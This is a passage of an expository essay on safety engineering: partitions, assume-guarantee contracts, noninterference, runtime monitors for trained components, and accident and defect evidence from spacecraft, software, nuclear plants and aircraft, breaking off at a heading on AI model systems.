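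Partitions also do not stop components from affecting each other through the physical process they control. Perfect partitions between the programs on Mars Polar Lander would not have kept the legs from disturbing the touchdown sensors, and the false signal would still have entered the software through an interface the engineers had approved.

IEEE 603 deals explicitly with one link of this kind. Suppose three protection channels measure the water level in a steam generator, and the reactor shuts down when any two report low water. The control system uses the sensor from one of these channels. If that sensor sticks at a high reading, the control system cuts the water supply and the real level falls. The channel with the faulty sensor still reads high, so the same fault has created the danger and disabled one of the three protection channels.

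An isolation device between the two systems cannot prevent this, because the effect travels through the water. The standard therefore requires protection that the same event cannot disable and that still works if one more component fails. With three channels, only two good ones remain after the sensor sticks, and both have to work. Adding a fourth leaves three good channels, so the reactor can still shut down if one of them fails.

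## Interface contracts and reasoning about the whole from its parts

Partitions let permitted messages through even when their contents are wrong, so engineers also write a contract for each component, stating its assumptions and guarantees. A narrow interface has few signals to describe, which keeps the contract short. If the contracts are compatible, engineers can work out how the whole system behaves without studying every component's internals, much as hiding design decisions, as Parnas proposed, lets programmers ignore one another's code.

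### The assume-guarantee rule

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, write ⟨A, M, P⟩ to mean that any system containing component M has property P if the system satisfies assumption A. For two components, M<sub>1</sub> and M<sub>2</sub>, the simplest rule is:

if ⟨A, M<sub>1</sub>, P⟩ and ⟨true, M<sub>2</sub>, A⟩, then ⟨true, M<sub>1</sub>∥M<sub>2</sub>, P⟩.

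In words, if M<sub>1</sub> ensures P whenever A holds, and M<sub>2</sub> ensures A without assuming anything, then the two running together ensure P.

The rule can save work. Suppose each component has 1,000 internal states. Together they have up to 1,000,000 combinations, and a direct proof of P may have to cover them all. If A can be described with 10 states, engineers can check each component against A separately, and each check covers at most 10,000 combinations. An engineer who later replaces M<sub>2</sub> has to repeat only the second check.

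All this holds only if the components have no hidden links, so Rushby asks engineers to provide precise interfaces and assurance that no such links exist.

### A better vision model that causes a crash

Consider a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). It can brake at 6 m/s², and its vision model detects obstacles 60 m ahead. P is "the car never hits a stationary obstacle", M<sub>1</sub> is the braking system and M<sub>2</sub> is the vision model. The distance the car needs to stop is

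vt + v<sup>2</sup>/2a,

where v is its speed, a is its deceleration, and t is the delay between an obstacle coming into range and the brakes taking effect. With a delay of 0.5 s, the car travels 10 m before it starts to brake and another 33 m while braking. It stops in about 43 m, with 17 m to spare.

The makers then install a more accurate vision model, which misses fewer obstacles but takes longer to process each image. The delay rises to 1.5 s, so the car travels 30 m before it starts to brake and needs 63 m in all to stop. It hits the obstacle at about 6 m/s, or 23 km/h.

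The new model is at least as good as the old one on everything in its contract, which covers range and accuracy but not delay, and the brakes have not changed. But ⟨A, M<sub>1</sub>, P⟩ was never true for the assumption A that the engineers wrote down. It was true only if the delay was also at most (60 − 33.3)/20 ≈ 1.33 s, and the old model happened to be fast enough.

Once the delay is in the contract, the makers can see their options. They can run the new model on a faster computer, have it detect obstacles from 64 m, or limit the car to 19 m/s. The formula also exposes other assumptions, such as how hard the car can brake. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs the full 60 m even with the old model.

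In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend that contracts for trained components include limits on delay. They also want the interface to define units, coordinate systems, how long an output remains valid, how uncertain it is, and what the component should report when it does not recognise something. A longer checklist makes engineers less likely to leave something out, but they still cannot prove that the list is complete.

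### Circular assumptions

Two components often depend on each other, so neither can guarantee anything without assuming something about the other. Suppose M<sub>1</sub> guarantees P<sub>1</sub> assuming P<sub>2</sub>, and M<sub>2</sub> guarantees P<sub>2</sub> assuming P<sub>1</sub>. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) uses a tiny example to show that this is enough to ensure the system has both properties for some choices of P<sub>1</sub> and P<sub>2</sub>, but not for others.

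Two programs share the variables c and d, which both start at 0. The first program repeatedly copies d into c, and the second repeatedly copies c into d. Consider two pairs of guarantees:

- c is always 0, and d is always 0.
- c eventually becomes 1, and d eventually becomes 1.

In both cases, each program keeps its guarantee if the other does. The first pair of guarantees holds for the combined system, but the second does not, because the programs keep copying zeros forever.

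"Always 0" is a safety property, meaning that any violation happens at a particular moment. Neither program can be the first to break its guarantee, because c cannot change until d has changed and d cannot change until c has. A program never breaks "eventually 1" at a particular moment, so there is no first violation to rule out, and each program can wait for the other indefinitely.

The circular argument therefore needs an extra condition. Abadi and Lamport require each guarantee to hold for at least one step longer than the assumption it depends on. If both guarantees hold at the start, each then ensures, step by step, that the other continues to hold.

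Engineers can often turn an "eventually" requirement into a safety property by setting a deadline. Suppose each program must set its variable to 1 within five steps, assuming that the other does the same. If the second program's variable, d, is still 0 at step five, then so is the first program's variable, c. The first program's guarantee therefore fails at the same step as its assumption, instead of holding for one step longer as required, and engineers can find the fault by checking that program on its own.

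### Contracts for components that fail

Verification shows that a system works when its components work, but aviation regulators also want to know what happens when components fail. Rushby (2001), in *Modular Certification*, asks whether engineers could certify aircraft components separately, and finds that in general they could not. He gives the example of Concorde's tyres, which normally interact with the rest of the aircraft mechanically, through the wheels, and thermally, because hot tyres warm the space they retract into. But a disintegrating tyre can also pierce the fuel tanks in the wings. A contract for the tyres would cover strength, grip and heat, so engineers would discover the danger to the tanks only by examining the tyres on that particular aircraft.

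Rushby thinks separate certification may be possible for programs that share a partitioned computer. Each program would need one guarantee for normal operation and weaker ones for various degrees of failure. A thrust reverser, which helps slow an aircraft after landing, might normally use sensor data from the engine controller. If the data stops or becomes corrupt, the reverser must detect this and respond safely. Its safety may still depend on the assumption that the engine has not gone out of control, which the engine controller has to guarantee anyway.

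The weaker guarantees risk what Rushby calls a "domino effect". If the engine controller falls back to a weaker guarantee, it can make the thrust reverser fall back, which makes the engine controller fall back further. He proposes numbering the guarantees from 0 for normal operation upwards as they weaken, and grading internal faults on the same scale. For example, a component must deliver level 2 or better if its own faults are no worse than level 2 and its neighbours all deliver level 2 or better. A failure in one component then can't push another to a level worse than that of the failure itself.

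He also advises against letting one component control another's progress. If a program waits for confirmation that its data has arrived, it may wait forever when the receiver fails. A sender that overwrites the old data and carries on is less coupled to the receiver, although the receiver must then handle missing or outdated data.

### Secure components, insecure system

Connected components can lose a property as a system even when each of them has it. One such property is noninterference, which requires that secret inputs not affect public outputs. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced it in 1982 for computers that handle both secret and public information. Their definition applies to deterministic systems, whose inputs fully determine their outputs. Researchers later extended it to nondeterministic systems by requiring that whatever an outsider sees be compatible with every possible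 sequence of secret inputs.

*Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) examines what happens when secure systems are connected. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), which Daryl McCullough co-wrote, gives an example of two machines that are each secure on their own but leak information once they are joined.

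Machines A and B each receive secret messages and can send their own at unpredictable times. Each machine counts the secret messages it receives and sends until a public "stop" signal, then publicly announces whether the total was odd or even. A determines when to send "stop", while B waits to receive it. An outsider who hears "odd" from either machine learns nothing about its secret inputs, because the machine could have sent any number of secret messages itself.

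Engineers now connect the two machines, so that A's secret messages go to B, B's go to A, and A's "stop" signal goes to B. Every message between them adds one to both totals. If no secret message arrives from outside, the two announcements always match. Suppose three messages pass between the machines and one more reaches A from outside. A has counted four and announces "even", while B has counted three and announces "odd", so an outsider knows that a secret message came in.

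The report's remedy is a stricter property called restrictiveness. Roughly, a secret input must not change anything that affects later public behaviour. B fails this condition because a secret message that arrives just before "stop" changes B's announcement and leaves B no time to send another message as cover. Brackin and colleagues prove that connecting two restrictive machines produces a restrictive system. For the deterministic machines that Goguen and Meseguer studied, restrictiveness is the same as noninterference, so the problem arises only with nondeterministic machines.

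The connection between A and B also forms a feedback loop, since secret messages travel both ways. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that connecting components preserves noninterference when there is no feedback, and gave a method for preserving it when there is. An engineer who needs secrecy can therefore let data flow in only one direction, or choose a property that is known to hold after components are connected. The rules for ordinary contracts do not help with noninterference, because they concern single runs, while noninterference compares different runs.

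### Why contracts are weaker for trained models

A trained model has no complete specification. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), its training data takes the place of one, but the data is always incomplete because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. It is not clear how to write "there is a car in this image" as a condition on pixels. Engineers therefore have to rely on testing, which covers only some of the possible inputs.

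One way round this is to work out what the rest of the system needs from the model. Păsăreanu and colleagues did this for TaxiNet, an experimental network that estimates from a picture of a taxiway how far an aircraft is from the centre line and which way it is pointing. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the line and turn no more than 35° away from it. Using a simplified model of the controller and the aircraft, they calculated the weakest assumption about the network under which the aircraft would stay within those limits.

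In the coarsest version, the position and the heading each have three possible values, so the network can produce nine different estimates. When the aircraft is far to the right and pointing further right, three of the nine are safe because they make the controller turn left, even though two of them are wrong. The assumption has only 7 states, compared with 99 for the controller and aircraft. In the finest version, it has 301, compared with 92,709.

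This establishes the first premise of the assume-guarantee rule, ⟨A, M<sub>1</sub>, P⟩. The second premise is that the network and its camera satisfy A in all conditions. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider this infeasible to prove. The network is too complex, and nobody can model the camera and every kind of light and weather precisely enough.

#### Dependence on the mix of inputs

Engineers can instead estimate how often a model satisfies its contract, but the estimate depends on which test cases they choose. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with trained components, defines the probability that a contract holds as the sum of the probabilities of all the runs that satisfy it. Suppose a car's vision model satisfies its contract on 99.9% of daytime trips and 98% of night trips. If a tenth of trips are at night, the model fails on 0.29% of all trips. If half are at night,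 it fails on 1.05%, more than three times as many, although the model has not changed.

The National Academies give the example of a medical imaging system trained on patients at a university hospital, which makes more errors at a hospital that treats a different mix of people, such as military veterans. Training usually aims for a low average error, so a model may do badly on rare cases with little effect on its score. It then makes more errors overall when those cases become common.

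Another weakness of the definition is that a run satisfies the contract whenever the assumption is false, because the contract guarantees nothing in that case. If a contract assumes daylight and 90% of the test runs are at night, the component scores at least 90% whatever it does. Engineers need to know how often the assumption held as well as how often the component satisfied the contract.

#### Changes that spread

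In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), D. Sculley and colleagues at Google described how changes spread through systems with trained models, a problem they summed up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model learns to use its inputs in combination, so when one input changes, retraining may alter how the model uses all the others. They also warned about models that learn to correct the errors of other models, and about "undeclared consumers", programs that create hidden links by using a model's output without the knowledge of the model's makers.

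The braking example can also show how fixing an error causes a crash. Suppose the original vision model, with its 0.5 s delay, reports every obstacle as 5 m closer than it is, and a trained planning model has learned to add 5 m. To avoid needless stops, the planner brakes only when its adjusted distance to an obstacle falls to 45 m. The car needs 43 m to stop, so this leaves 2 m to spare. Engineers then correct the vision model's distances without changing its delay. The planner still adds 5 m, so it brakes when the obstacle is really 40 m away, and the car crashes. A contract that covered delay would not have prevented this unless it also recorded that the planner relied on the error.

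Such changes are likely to be routine. The National Academies expect systems that operate in the open world to keep encountering things that were not in their training data. When a new kind of vehicle appears on the road, engineers have to collect examples, retrain the vision model and adjust the program that plans the car's path. Zheng and colleagues treat contracts as versioned documents that change with the model, its training data and its operating conditions. They argue that engineers need not verify the whole system again after an update if the new model meets the same contract. This saves a lot of work, but it is safe only if the contract includes everything that other components have come to rely on.

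### Monitors that can override a trained component

Since engineers cannot prove that a large trained model satisfies its contract, they often limit what it can do. In the Simplex architecture, which *Runtime Assurance for Complex Autonomy* dates to the 1990s and 2000s, a capable but unverified controller normally runs the system. A monitor checks for danger and can switch control to a simple, verified controller. The simple controller may do the job badly or not at all, so long as it keeps the system safe. A variant called shielding leaves the capable controller in charge but blocks or changes its individual actions.

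In the braking example, the monitor could be a short program connected to a radar. Suppose it checks the distance ahead every 0.1 s and the brakes take another 0.1 s to respond. At 20 m/s, the car travels 2 m during each of those intervals and 33.3 m while braking, so the monitor must apply the brakes if an obstacle comes within 37.3 m. The original vision model starts braking at 50 m, so the monitor never has to act. The slower model would not start until 30 m, so the monitor takes over and the car stops in time. Engineers have to verify the radar, the brakes and a few lines of arithmetic, but can leave the vision model out of the proof.

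This design is strong when a simple sensor can measure the danger directly and a simple action removes it, and weaker when either is missing.

#### When the monitor cannot see the danger

TaxiNet is a harder case, because the aircraft may have no other way to measure its position. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore built a monitor that uses only the network's estimates and allows for any of them being wrong. It can still keep the aircraft safe, since the starting position is known and the estimates determine the controller's commands. If the aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead, and every estimate makes the controller go straight, the aircraft stays on the line even if the estimates are wrong. But this relies on an accurate model of how the aircraft moves. A strong gust of wind could push it off course without changing anything the monitor takes into account.

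The researchers confirmed that the monitor kept the simulated aircraft safe, then used the network's error rates on 11,108 images to calculate how often the monitor would intervene. For both a more accurate and a less accurate version of the network, the chance of at least one intervention approached certainty as the journey got longer, though more slowly for the more accurate one. This is hard to avoid when a monitor makes many checks. If each check independently has a 0.1% chance of raising an alarm, the chance of at least one alarm in 1,000 checks is 63%.

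Some monitors are trained models. A self-driving car approved only for motorways in good weather needs a fog detector, and the National Academies point out that a trained detector will make mistakes. Detectors for unfamiliar objects have a deeper problem, because a model learns only the features it needs for its training task and may fail to flag a new object that differs in some other way. Engineers can test such a detector on objects left out of its training, but they cannot check before deployment whether those objects resemble the unfamiliar ones it will encounter.

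Zheng and colleagues add that some properties depend on the future or on physical conditions that no sensor measures, and that others take too long to check while the system is running. Messages in ordinary language between AI agents are also hard to monitor, because there may be no exact rule for the monitor to apply.

#### When there is no safe fallback

A car can usually brake and a drone can often hover, but a surgical robot halfway through a cut may have no simple action that is sure to be safe. Even where a fallback exists, the monitor has to switch to it early enough. In the braking example, the same monitor with a 30 m threshold would detect every obstacle but trigger the brakes too late to prevent a crash.

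An intervention can also cause harm. The proof for the braking monitor covers only stationary obstacles ahead, not traffic behind. If the radar mistakes a metal sign for an obstacle and the car brakes hard on a motorway, a lorry behind may hit it. Preventing that would take a requirement about traffic behind, a sensor to measure it, and a rule for choosing between the risk of a collision ahead and the risk of one behind.

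## Evidence from accident, fault and reliability records

Partitions, contracts and monitors all depend on the idea that systems fail less often when their components interact less. Experiments support parts of this idea. For example, when Bechtel and Yun limited how fast each core of a processor could write to memory, programs on some cores could no longer cripple a program on another. It is much harder to show that limiting interaction reduces accidents in whole aircraft, plants or programs.

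### What would count as evidence

The best evidence would come from comparing two fleets of aircraft that do the same work for the same number of hours and differ only in how much their components can interact. Nobody runs such experiments, and accidents are so rare that even a large experiment might be inconclusive.

Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, reports that aircraft of the generation before software became widespread had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and that system failures caused about 10% of these. He also describes a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10 million hours in all. At the old rate, the expected number of serious accidents caused by system failures in this fleet would be about one, or 0.5 if better separation halved the rate. The chance of having no such accident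 would be about 37% at the old rate and 61% at the halved rate, so a record without one would be only weak evidence that separation had helped.

If failures occur at random at a rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e<sup>−rT</sup>. This falls to 5% when rT is about 3. A failure-free record of T hours therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above 3/T. To confirm the aviation target of one failure in a billion hours, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 300 fleets like Rushby's.

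Researchers therefore mostly study events that happen more often, such as faults found in testing or bugs fixed after release. This gives them enough data, but they have to assume that what reduces minor faults also reduces accidents. They also have to rule out other explanations, since systems with more interaction tend to be larger, and large systems have more faults anyway.

### Faults in spacecraft software

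In *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, Lutz (1993) studied 387 software errors that engineers found while integrating and testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. She classed 87 Voyager errors and 122 Galileo errors as safety-related because their effects could have been significant or catastrophic. She traced each error from the program fault to a human mistake, and then to a weakness in how the project worked.

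Behavioural faults, in which the software performed a required function incorrectly, made up 52% of the safety-related errors on Voyager and 47% on Galileo. The others were missing operations, wrong values in conditions or limits, and incorrect interactions with other components. Faults at interfaces were therefore probably a minority on both spacecraft.

The interface faults came overwhelmingly from misunderstandings between teams, often between software developers and systems engineers, and seldom from misunderstandings within one. Typically nobody had documented how the hardware behaved or told the programmers what an interface required. Something similar seems to have happened on Mars Polar Lander, where the software team may not have known that unfolding the legs could disturb the touchdown sensors.

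This evidence supports precise interfaces, but not separation in general. Lutz recommends that teams responsible for different parts of a system keep communicating about the whole system, because a change that seems to concern one component often turns out later to affect others. Separating teams as strictly as components might cause more of these faults.

The main weakness of the data is that it lacks a baseline, such as the share of the code that interfaces make up. Suppose a quarter of a system's faults are at its interfaces. If interfaces account for 5% of the code, they have about six times as many faults per line as the rest. If they account for half of the code, they have only a third as many per line. The figures also depend on when faults are counted, because teams usually test their own modules before integration, which removes many internal faults and leaves a larger share at interfaces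 and in requirements.

NASA (2013) published an engineer's account of a similar review, which found that most of 130 root causes came from a poor understanding of what a function or interface had to do, not from coding errors. The account groups functions and interfaces together, so it doesn't show how many of the problems involved interaction. But coding faults are among the most common types in fault records from other NASA software.

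Lutz and Mikulski (2004), in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, report that spacecraft engineers keep discovering requirements after launch. If so, even a careful contract between two components will probably need changes once the system is in use.

### Coupling and defects in ordinary software

Commercial software offers far more data than spacecraft do. Many researchers have counted the links between pieces of a program, and they have usually found more faults in the pieces with more links. This may be only because larger pieces have more of both.

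Suppose 40% of a program's large pieces have a fault, compared with 10% of its small pieces, and large pieces average ten links while small pieces average two. Pieces with more links will then tend to be faulty more often. But if, among pieces of the same size, those with more links are no more likely to be faulty, the difference in fault rates comes from size alone.

El Emam, Benlarbi and Goel (1999), in *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-oriented Metrics*, tested this on a large telecommunications program. They recorded which of its classes (units of code that combine data with the functions that use it) had faults that caused failures for customers. Like earlier studies, they first found that coupling and other structural measures were associated with such faults. After they controlled for class size, none of the measures was associated with faults.

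The same group obtained a less negative result from another telecommunications system. In *A Validation of Object-oriented Metrics*, El Emam, Benlarbi and colleagues (1999) analysed 85 classes, 31 of which had caused at least one failure in the field. Four of the 24 structural measures were still associated with faults after allowing for class size, and two of those were useful for predicting which classes would be faulty. Both measured coupling, and one was the number of other classes to which a class was linked.

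This gives some support for limiting links, but the sample was small. The researchers also tested each of the 24 measures at the 5% level, so about one would be expected to pass by chance.

Evanco (2003), in *Comments on "The confounding effect of class size"*, disputes correcting for class size. He argues that a confounder must come before coupling in the chain of causes, and that size does not. If a programmer has to write more code to connect a class to others, the extra size is partly a result of the coupling. Comparing only classes of equal size would hide some of the harm from coupling. The effect of coupling is probably smaller than the raw figures suggest, but it may be larger than the corrected ones suggest.

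#### A larger study

Sturtevant (2013), in *System Design and the Cost of Architectural Complexity*, had much more data. He studied eight releases of a large commercial program, with roughly 12,000 files in each, which gave him 94,364 observations. For each file, he worked out how many others it depended on and how many depended on it, including indirect links through other files. He then sorted the files into four groups:

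- **Peripheral** files have few links in either direction.
- **Utility** files serve many others but depend on few.
- **Control** files depend on many others but serve few.
- **Core** files have many links in both directions.

He measured defects by counting the changes that programmers made to a file to fix bugs during one release. He allowed for the file's length and age, the number of changes made for other reasons, and the complexity of the code inside it. The table gives his estimates for files that are average in other respects.

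| Code inside the file | Bug fixes per 100 peripheral files | Per 100 utility files | Per 100 control files | Per 100 core files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low complexity | 6 | 9 | 14 | 20 |
| High complexity | 14 | 21 | 33 | 47 |

Core files needed 3.4 times as many bug fixes as peripheral files with equally complex code. Code complexity had a smaller effect, a factor of about 2.3 between the two rows. Sturtevant controlled for file length, which addresses El Emam's main criticism for this program.

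Another possible explanation is that people find a larger share of the bugs in core files, because more of the program uses those files. The same files also appear in release after release, so the 94,364 observations contain less information than that many independent observations would. All the data comes from one company.

The study also compares files within one program. Sturtevant did not examine whether removing links from a file reduces its bugs, and he recommends before-and-after studies of this. The company later began dividing its code into modules with explicit interfaces, and its chief executive told him that this was the most important thing it could do for quality. Sturtevant had no data from after the change to test this informed opinion. He also warns that his figures cannot measure complexity's risk to public safety. Most bugs in commercial software harm nobody, and dangerous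 ones may have different causes.

Sturtevant and Alan MacCormack, who supervised the thesis, studied the link between coupling and defects again in *Technical debt and system architecture* (MacCormack and Sturtevant, 2016). Sosa, Mihm and Browning (2013) looked at cycles, in which components depend on each other directly or through other components. They found that cycles had a separate effect on the number of defects, about as large as the effect of how well a product was divided into modules. This fits the analysis of feedback loops, in which the pattern of links matters as well as their number. A designer who can remove only a few links should probably start with those that close a loop.

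These studies cover a small part of the subject. Hansen, Jonasson and Neukirchen (2011) observed that engineers generally agree that the structure of software affects its quality, but that few researchers have tested this.

### Is Perrow's theory right?

Perrow predicted that accidents are inevitable in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. In the 1980s, Todd La Porte and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that seemed to prove him wrong. They spent long periods observing US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant, all of which had hazardous, complicated operations but very few serious accidents. The researchers credited constant training, people checking one another's work, and letting whoever knows most take charge in an emergency. Their account became known as high-reliability theory.

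The Berkeley group chose organisations that already had good safety records and did not compare them with similar ones that had bad records. Staff in organisations with worse records might also train constantly and check one another's work. The field studies are therefore good evidence of how these organisations operated, but weaker evidence of why they had so few accidents.

Some of the organisations were also less tightly coupled than they appear. Dulac and colleagues use air traffic control as their example of decoupling. On an aircraft carrier, any sailor who sees a danger on the flight deck can stop operations, which gives the crew time to deal with it before the next aircraft lands. These examples count against Perrow's claim that organisations cannot manage such systems safely, but they are consistent with the principle of limiting interaction.

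#### Near misses with nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories on the US nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). These forces looked like a success for high-reliability theory because they had strict discipline, ample money and no accidental nuclear explosion. But Sagan found a long series of dangerous incidents in their records.

During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, for example, a US radar station reported that a missile launched from Cuba was about to hit Florida. The operators were running a test tape simulating such an attack when a satellite appeared over the horizon. The tape, radar and satellite were all working normally, but the operators mistook the combination for a real launch.

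Another of Sagan's cases concerns a backup. The United States kept a bomber flying near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland so that, if the radar went silent, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it. In January 1968, one of these bombers caught fire and crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. The backup had created a new way for both sources of information to fail together. If the bomber had hit the radar, or if one of its bombs had produced a nuclear explosion, commanders would have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber, as they expected to in an attack.

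Sagan concluded that the nuclear forces were less safe than their record implied, and that officials often played down incidents instead of learning from them. High-reliability researchers can reply that every near miss ended safely, so the safeguards must have worked. The accident record is too short to show whether the system is very safe or has been lucky. By the 3/T rule, about 75 years without an accidental nuclear war rules out, with 95% confidence, only risks above 4% a year.

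The near misses show that unplanned interactions occur in well-funded, disciplined organisations, and that extra safeguards can create some of them. They do not show how often such interactions occur, because Sagan could not count unrecorded incidents or compare these forces with more loosely coupled ones.

#### Can anyone measure complexity and coupling?

The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins objected that Perrow never defined his two dimensions clearly enough to measure, and that the theory explains only a small number of accidents. Leveson's group defines coupling differently from Perrow, so two analysts could rank the same plants differently.

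Hopkins also denied that Three Mile Island was a "normal" accident. Eighteen months earlier, a valve had stuck open at another American reactor, Davis-Besse, and the operators there had made a similar mistake. Warnings about that incident never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. Hopkins blames management for this, which suggests that better communication could have prevented the accident without a design change. His argument weakens the case that the accident was inevitable, but complexity may still have contributed, since a simpler plant would have been easier to understand even without the warning.

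Accident investigations are a poor way to decide between such explanations, because one accident often fits several theories. *Organisational accidents and resilience organisations*, from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, presents six perspectives on accidents and applies Perrow's to a railway accident at Åsta and a blow-out on the Snorre A oil platform. This may help people understand what happened, but to test the theory, researchers also need to study complex systems that did not have accidents.

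A few researchers have compared plants in this way. *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) reports a statistical test of Perrow's theory, and notes that there had been few others since his book appeared in 1984. Wolf (2002), in *Normal accident theory validated*, studied 70 US refineries over the years 1993 to 1997. He associated a refinery's resources with coupling, presumably because a plant with more people, equipment and money has more slack. He found a significant relationship between resources and reliability (p = 0.01). If there were no real link, a result at least this strong would appear in about one sample in a hundred.

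This partly answers the objection about measurement, because Wolf found measures he could apply to dozens of plants. His title claims more than the result can support. A refinery with more money can also hire better staff, replace worn equipment and repair faults sooner. Any of these would make it more reliable even if coupling had no effect, and high-reliability theory would predict the same result. The significance level also does not show the size of the effect.

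Wolf's sample contains only refineries, all of which Perrow would class as complex and tightly coupled. The comparison is fairer because the plants do similar work, but it leaves out most of the range of systems covered by Perrow's prediction. Such a study cannot show that accidents are inevitable. It can show at most that they are more frequent in some plants than in others, which is enough for a designer deciding whether to add slack.

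### Nuclear records and safety standards

Reactor operators regularly test their backup equipment and record the failures, so reactors might be a better place to measure the effects of separation. Since the 1990s, several countries have pooled their records of common-cause failures through an exchange that the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency runs. Analysts use such records to estimate β, which in the beta-factor model is the fraction of a component's failures that have a shared cause.

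Even so, the number of useful events is small. Suppose each of two channels fails once in 1,000 tests, and 5% of those failures have a common cause that disables both. If operators test both channels together every month for 40 years in 100 such systems, they do 48,000 tests, and a common cause would be expected to disable both channels in about 2.4 of them. If better separation cut the common-cause share from 5% to 2.5%, the expected number would fall to 1.2. Counts this small could not reliably distinguish the two designs, even with 4,000 system-years of data.

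Analysts can get more data from the records by combining different types of equipment and including partial failures. But they have to judge whether two pump failures a week apart had the same cause, and whether a fault in one plant could have happened in another. Their estimates of β are useful for calculating risk but are weaker evidence about the effect of separation, since plants with more separation may also be newer or better maintained.

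Regulation makes the comparison harder still. US rules require every reactor to separate protection from control, so there are no American plants without this separation to compare against. The rule may be very effective, but its adoption does not show that it is.

Standards are best treated as recorded judgement. Rushby explains that experts from industry and government debate what evidence of safety a standard should require, but generally don't write down their reasons. His example is a testing rule for the most critical aircraft software. Engineers must derive tests from the requirements and then check how thoroughly those tests exercise the code. The rule may exist to ensure thorough testing, but it also forces engineers to write detailed requirements and reveals code that can never run. Nobody can measure how well the rule works without knowing which of these purposes it serves.

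The judgement in aviation standards is well founded, because investigators examine every accident and the lessons go into later rules. Engineers therefore have reason to follow them. But ten standards that all require independence don't count as ten separate pieces of evidence, since their committees may have relied on the same experience and copied from one another.

### The service record of aircraft

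Passenger aircraft have used partitioned computers since the 1990s. By about 2012, software had spread to most functions of an aircraft, but Rushby wrote that no one had attributed a crash in passenger service to a software error, at least among airlines that met North American or Western European standards.

The record covers both aircraft with separate computers and aircraft with shared, partitioned ones, so it cannot show which design is safer. Rushby lists several other reasons for the good record. New passenger aircraft closely resemble old ones. Few companies build their systems, and most have long experience and a strong safety culture. Manufacturers such as Boeing and Airbus work closely with their suppliers, and engineers test the software extensively in the complete aircraft. Rushby concludes that the certification process seems to work well, but that nobody knows exactly how well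 or why.

He also doubts that the software is as reliable as the lack of crashes might suggest. By then it had been involved in one accident with serious injuries and several lesser incidents, and the programs concerned had flown far fewer than a billion hours. He estimates that recent aircraft software fails about once in ten million hours, or more often, which is at least 100 times the rate allowed for catastrophic failures. Most of these failures were not catastrophic, however.

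Rushby uses a formula to explain how such a rate could arise. Let p be the probability that a program contains any flaw that could make it unsafe, and f the probability that it fails if it does contain one. The probability of failure is at most p × f. Nuclear regulators assume that every program has flaws (p = 1) and require enough testing to show that f is below about 1 in 1,000. Aviation regulators assume that any flaw will cause a failure (f = 1), so they rely entirely on careful development to keep p low. If testing of complete aircraft keeps f below 1 in 1,000, p needs to be only 1 in 10,000 to achieve a failure rate of 1 in 10 million. On these figures, much of the industry's success comes from testing that it leaves out of its safety argument.

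The incidents give some evidence about interaction. In one, a fault in one system had a dangerous effect in another. False signals that a thrust reverser had unlatched caused the slats, which help the wings produce lift at low speed, to retract during take-off. Rushby says that regulators have learned from experience to expect such interactions between supposedly separate systems.

Essentially all the software failures in the incident reports came from bad requirements, and none from programming errors. This agrees with what Lutz found in spacecraft. Partitions would therefore have prevented few of the failures in the reports, because a partition does not stop a program from carrying out a wrong requirement. However, the sample is biased, because companies do not publish their internal fault data and outsiders learn only about the faults that caused an incident. If partitions stop most programming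 errors from having visible effects, those errors will be missing from the reports.

One of the largest recent improvements in aviation safety came from adding a connection between systems. Half of all aviation deaths once occurred when disoriented pilots flew working aircraft into the ground. A newer warning system, which compares the aircraft's position with a map of the terrain, has largely eliminated such accidents. It depends on software and on data from other systems, so a rule to minimise connections regardless of the consequences would have prohibited it.

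In *Software Error Incident Categorizations in Aerospace* (2023), Lorraine Prokop, a software specialist at NASA, sorted more recent incidents by how the software had failed. She attributed about 40% of the errors to missing code, and none to compilers, programming languages, operating systems or development tools. The lack of operating system faults is mildly reassuring about partitioning, which relies on the operating system's kernel. But the list of incidents has no comparison group, and many of them involved spacecraft.

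Prokop (2024) lists the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, among significant software failures. The crashes killed 346 people and are the main reason Rushby's statement needs qualifying today. Prokop counts any case in which software or automation behaved unexpectedly and caused a death, an injury, the loss of a mission or a serious near miss, though she notes that the root cause may lie elsewhere. On the 737 MAX, a program that could push the nose down relied on one sensor at a time. In both crashes that sensor gave a false reading, and the program responded as its designers had specified.

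This was clearly a failure of interaction, though whether it was also a software error depends on the definition. A partition would not have blocked the reading, because the program was meant to receive it. Comparing the reading with that of the aircraft's second sensor would have exposed the fault, and Boeing later added that check. US rules already required that no single failure could cause a catastrophe. But Boeing had assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would react in time, so it rated this failure as less than catastrophic and allowed the program to depend on a single sensor.

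## Limiting interaction in systems built from AI models

On the Boeing 737 MAX, a faulty sensor could send the flight program nothing but a wrong angle. Links between AI models are seldom so restricted. A language model takes in and produces text, and anything it reads can change what it does next. Engineers who want to limit interaction therefore have to build the limits outside the models.

### Why free text makes a weak boundary

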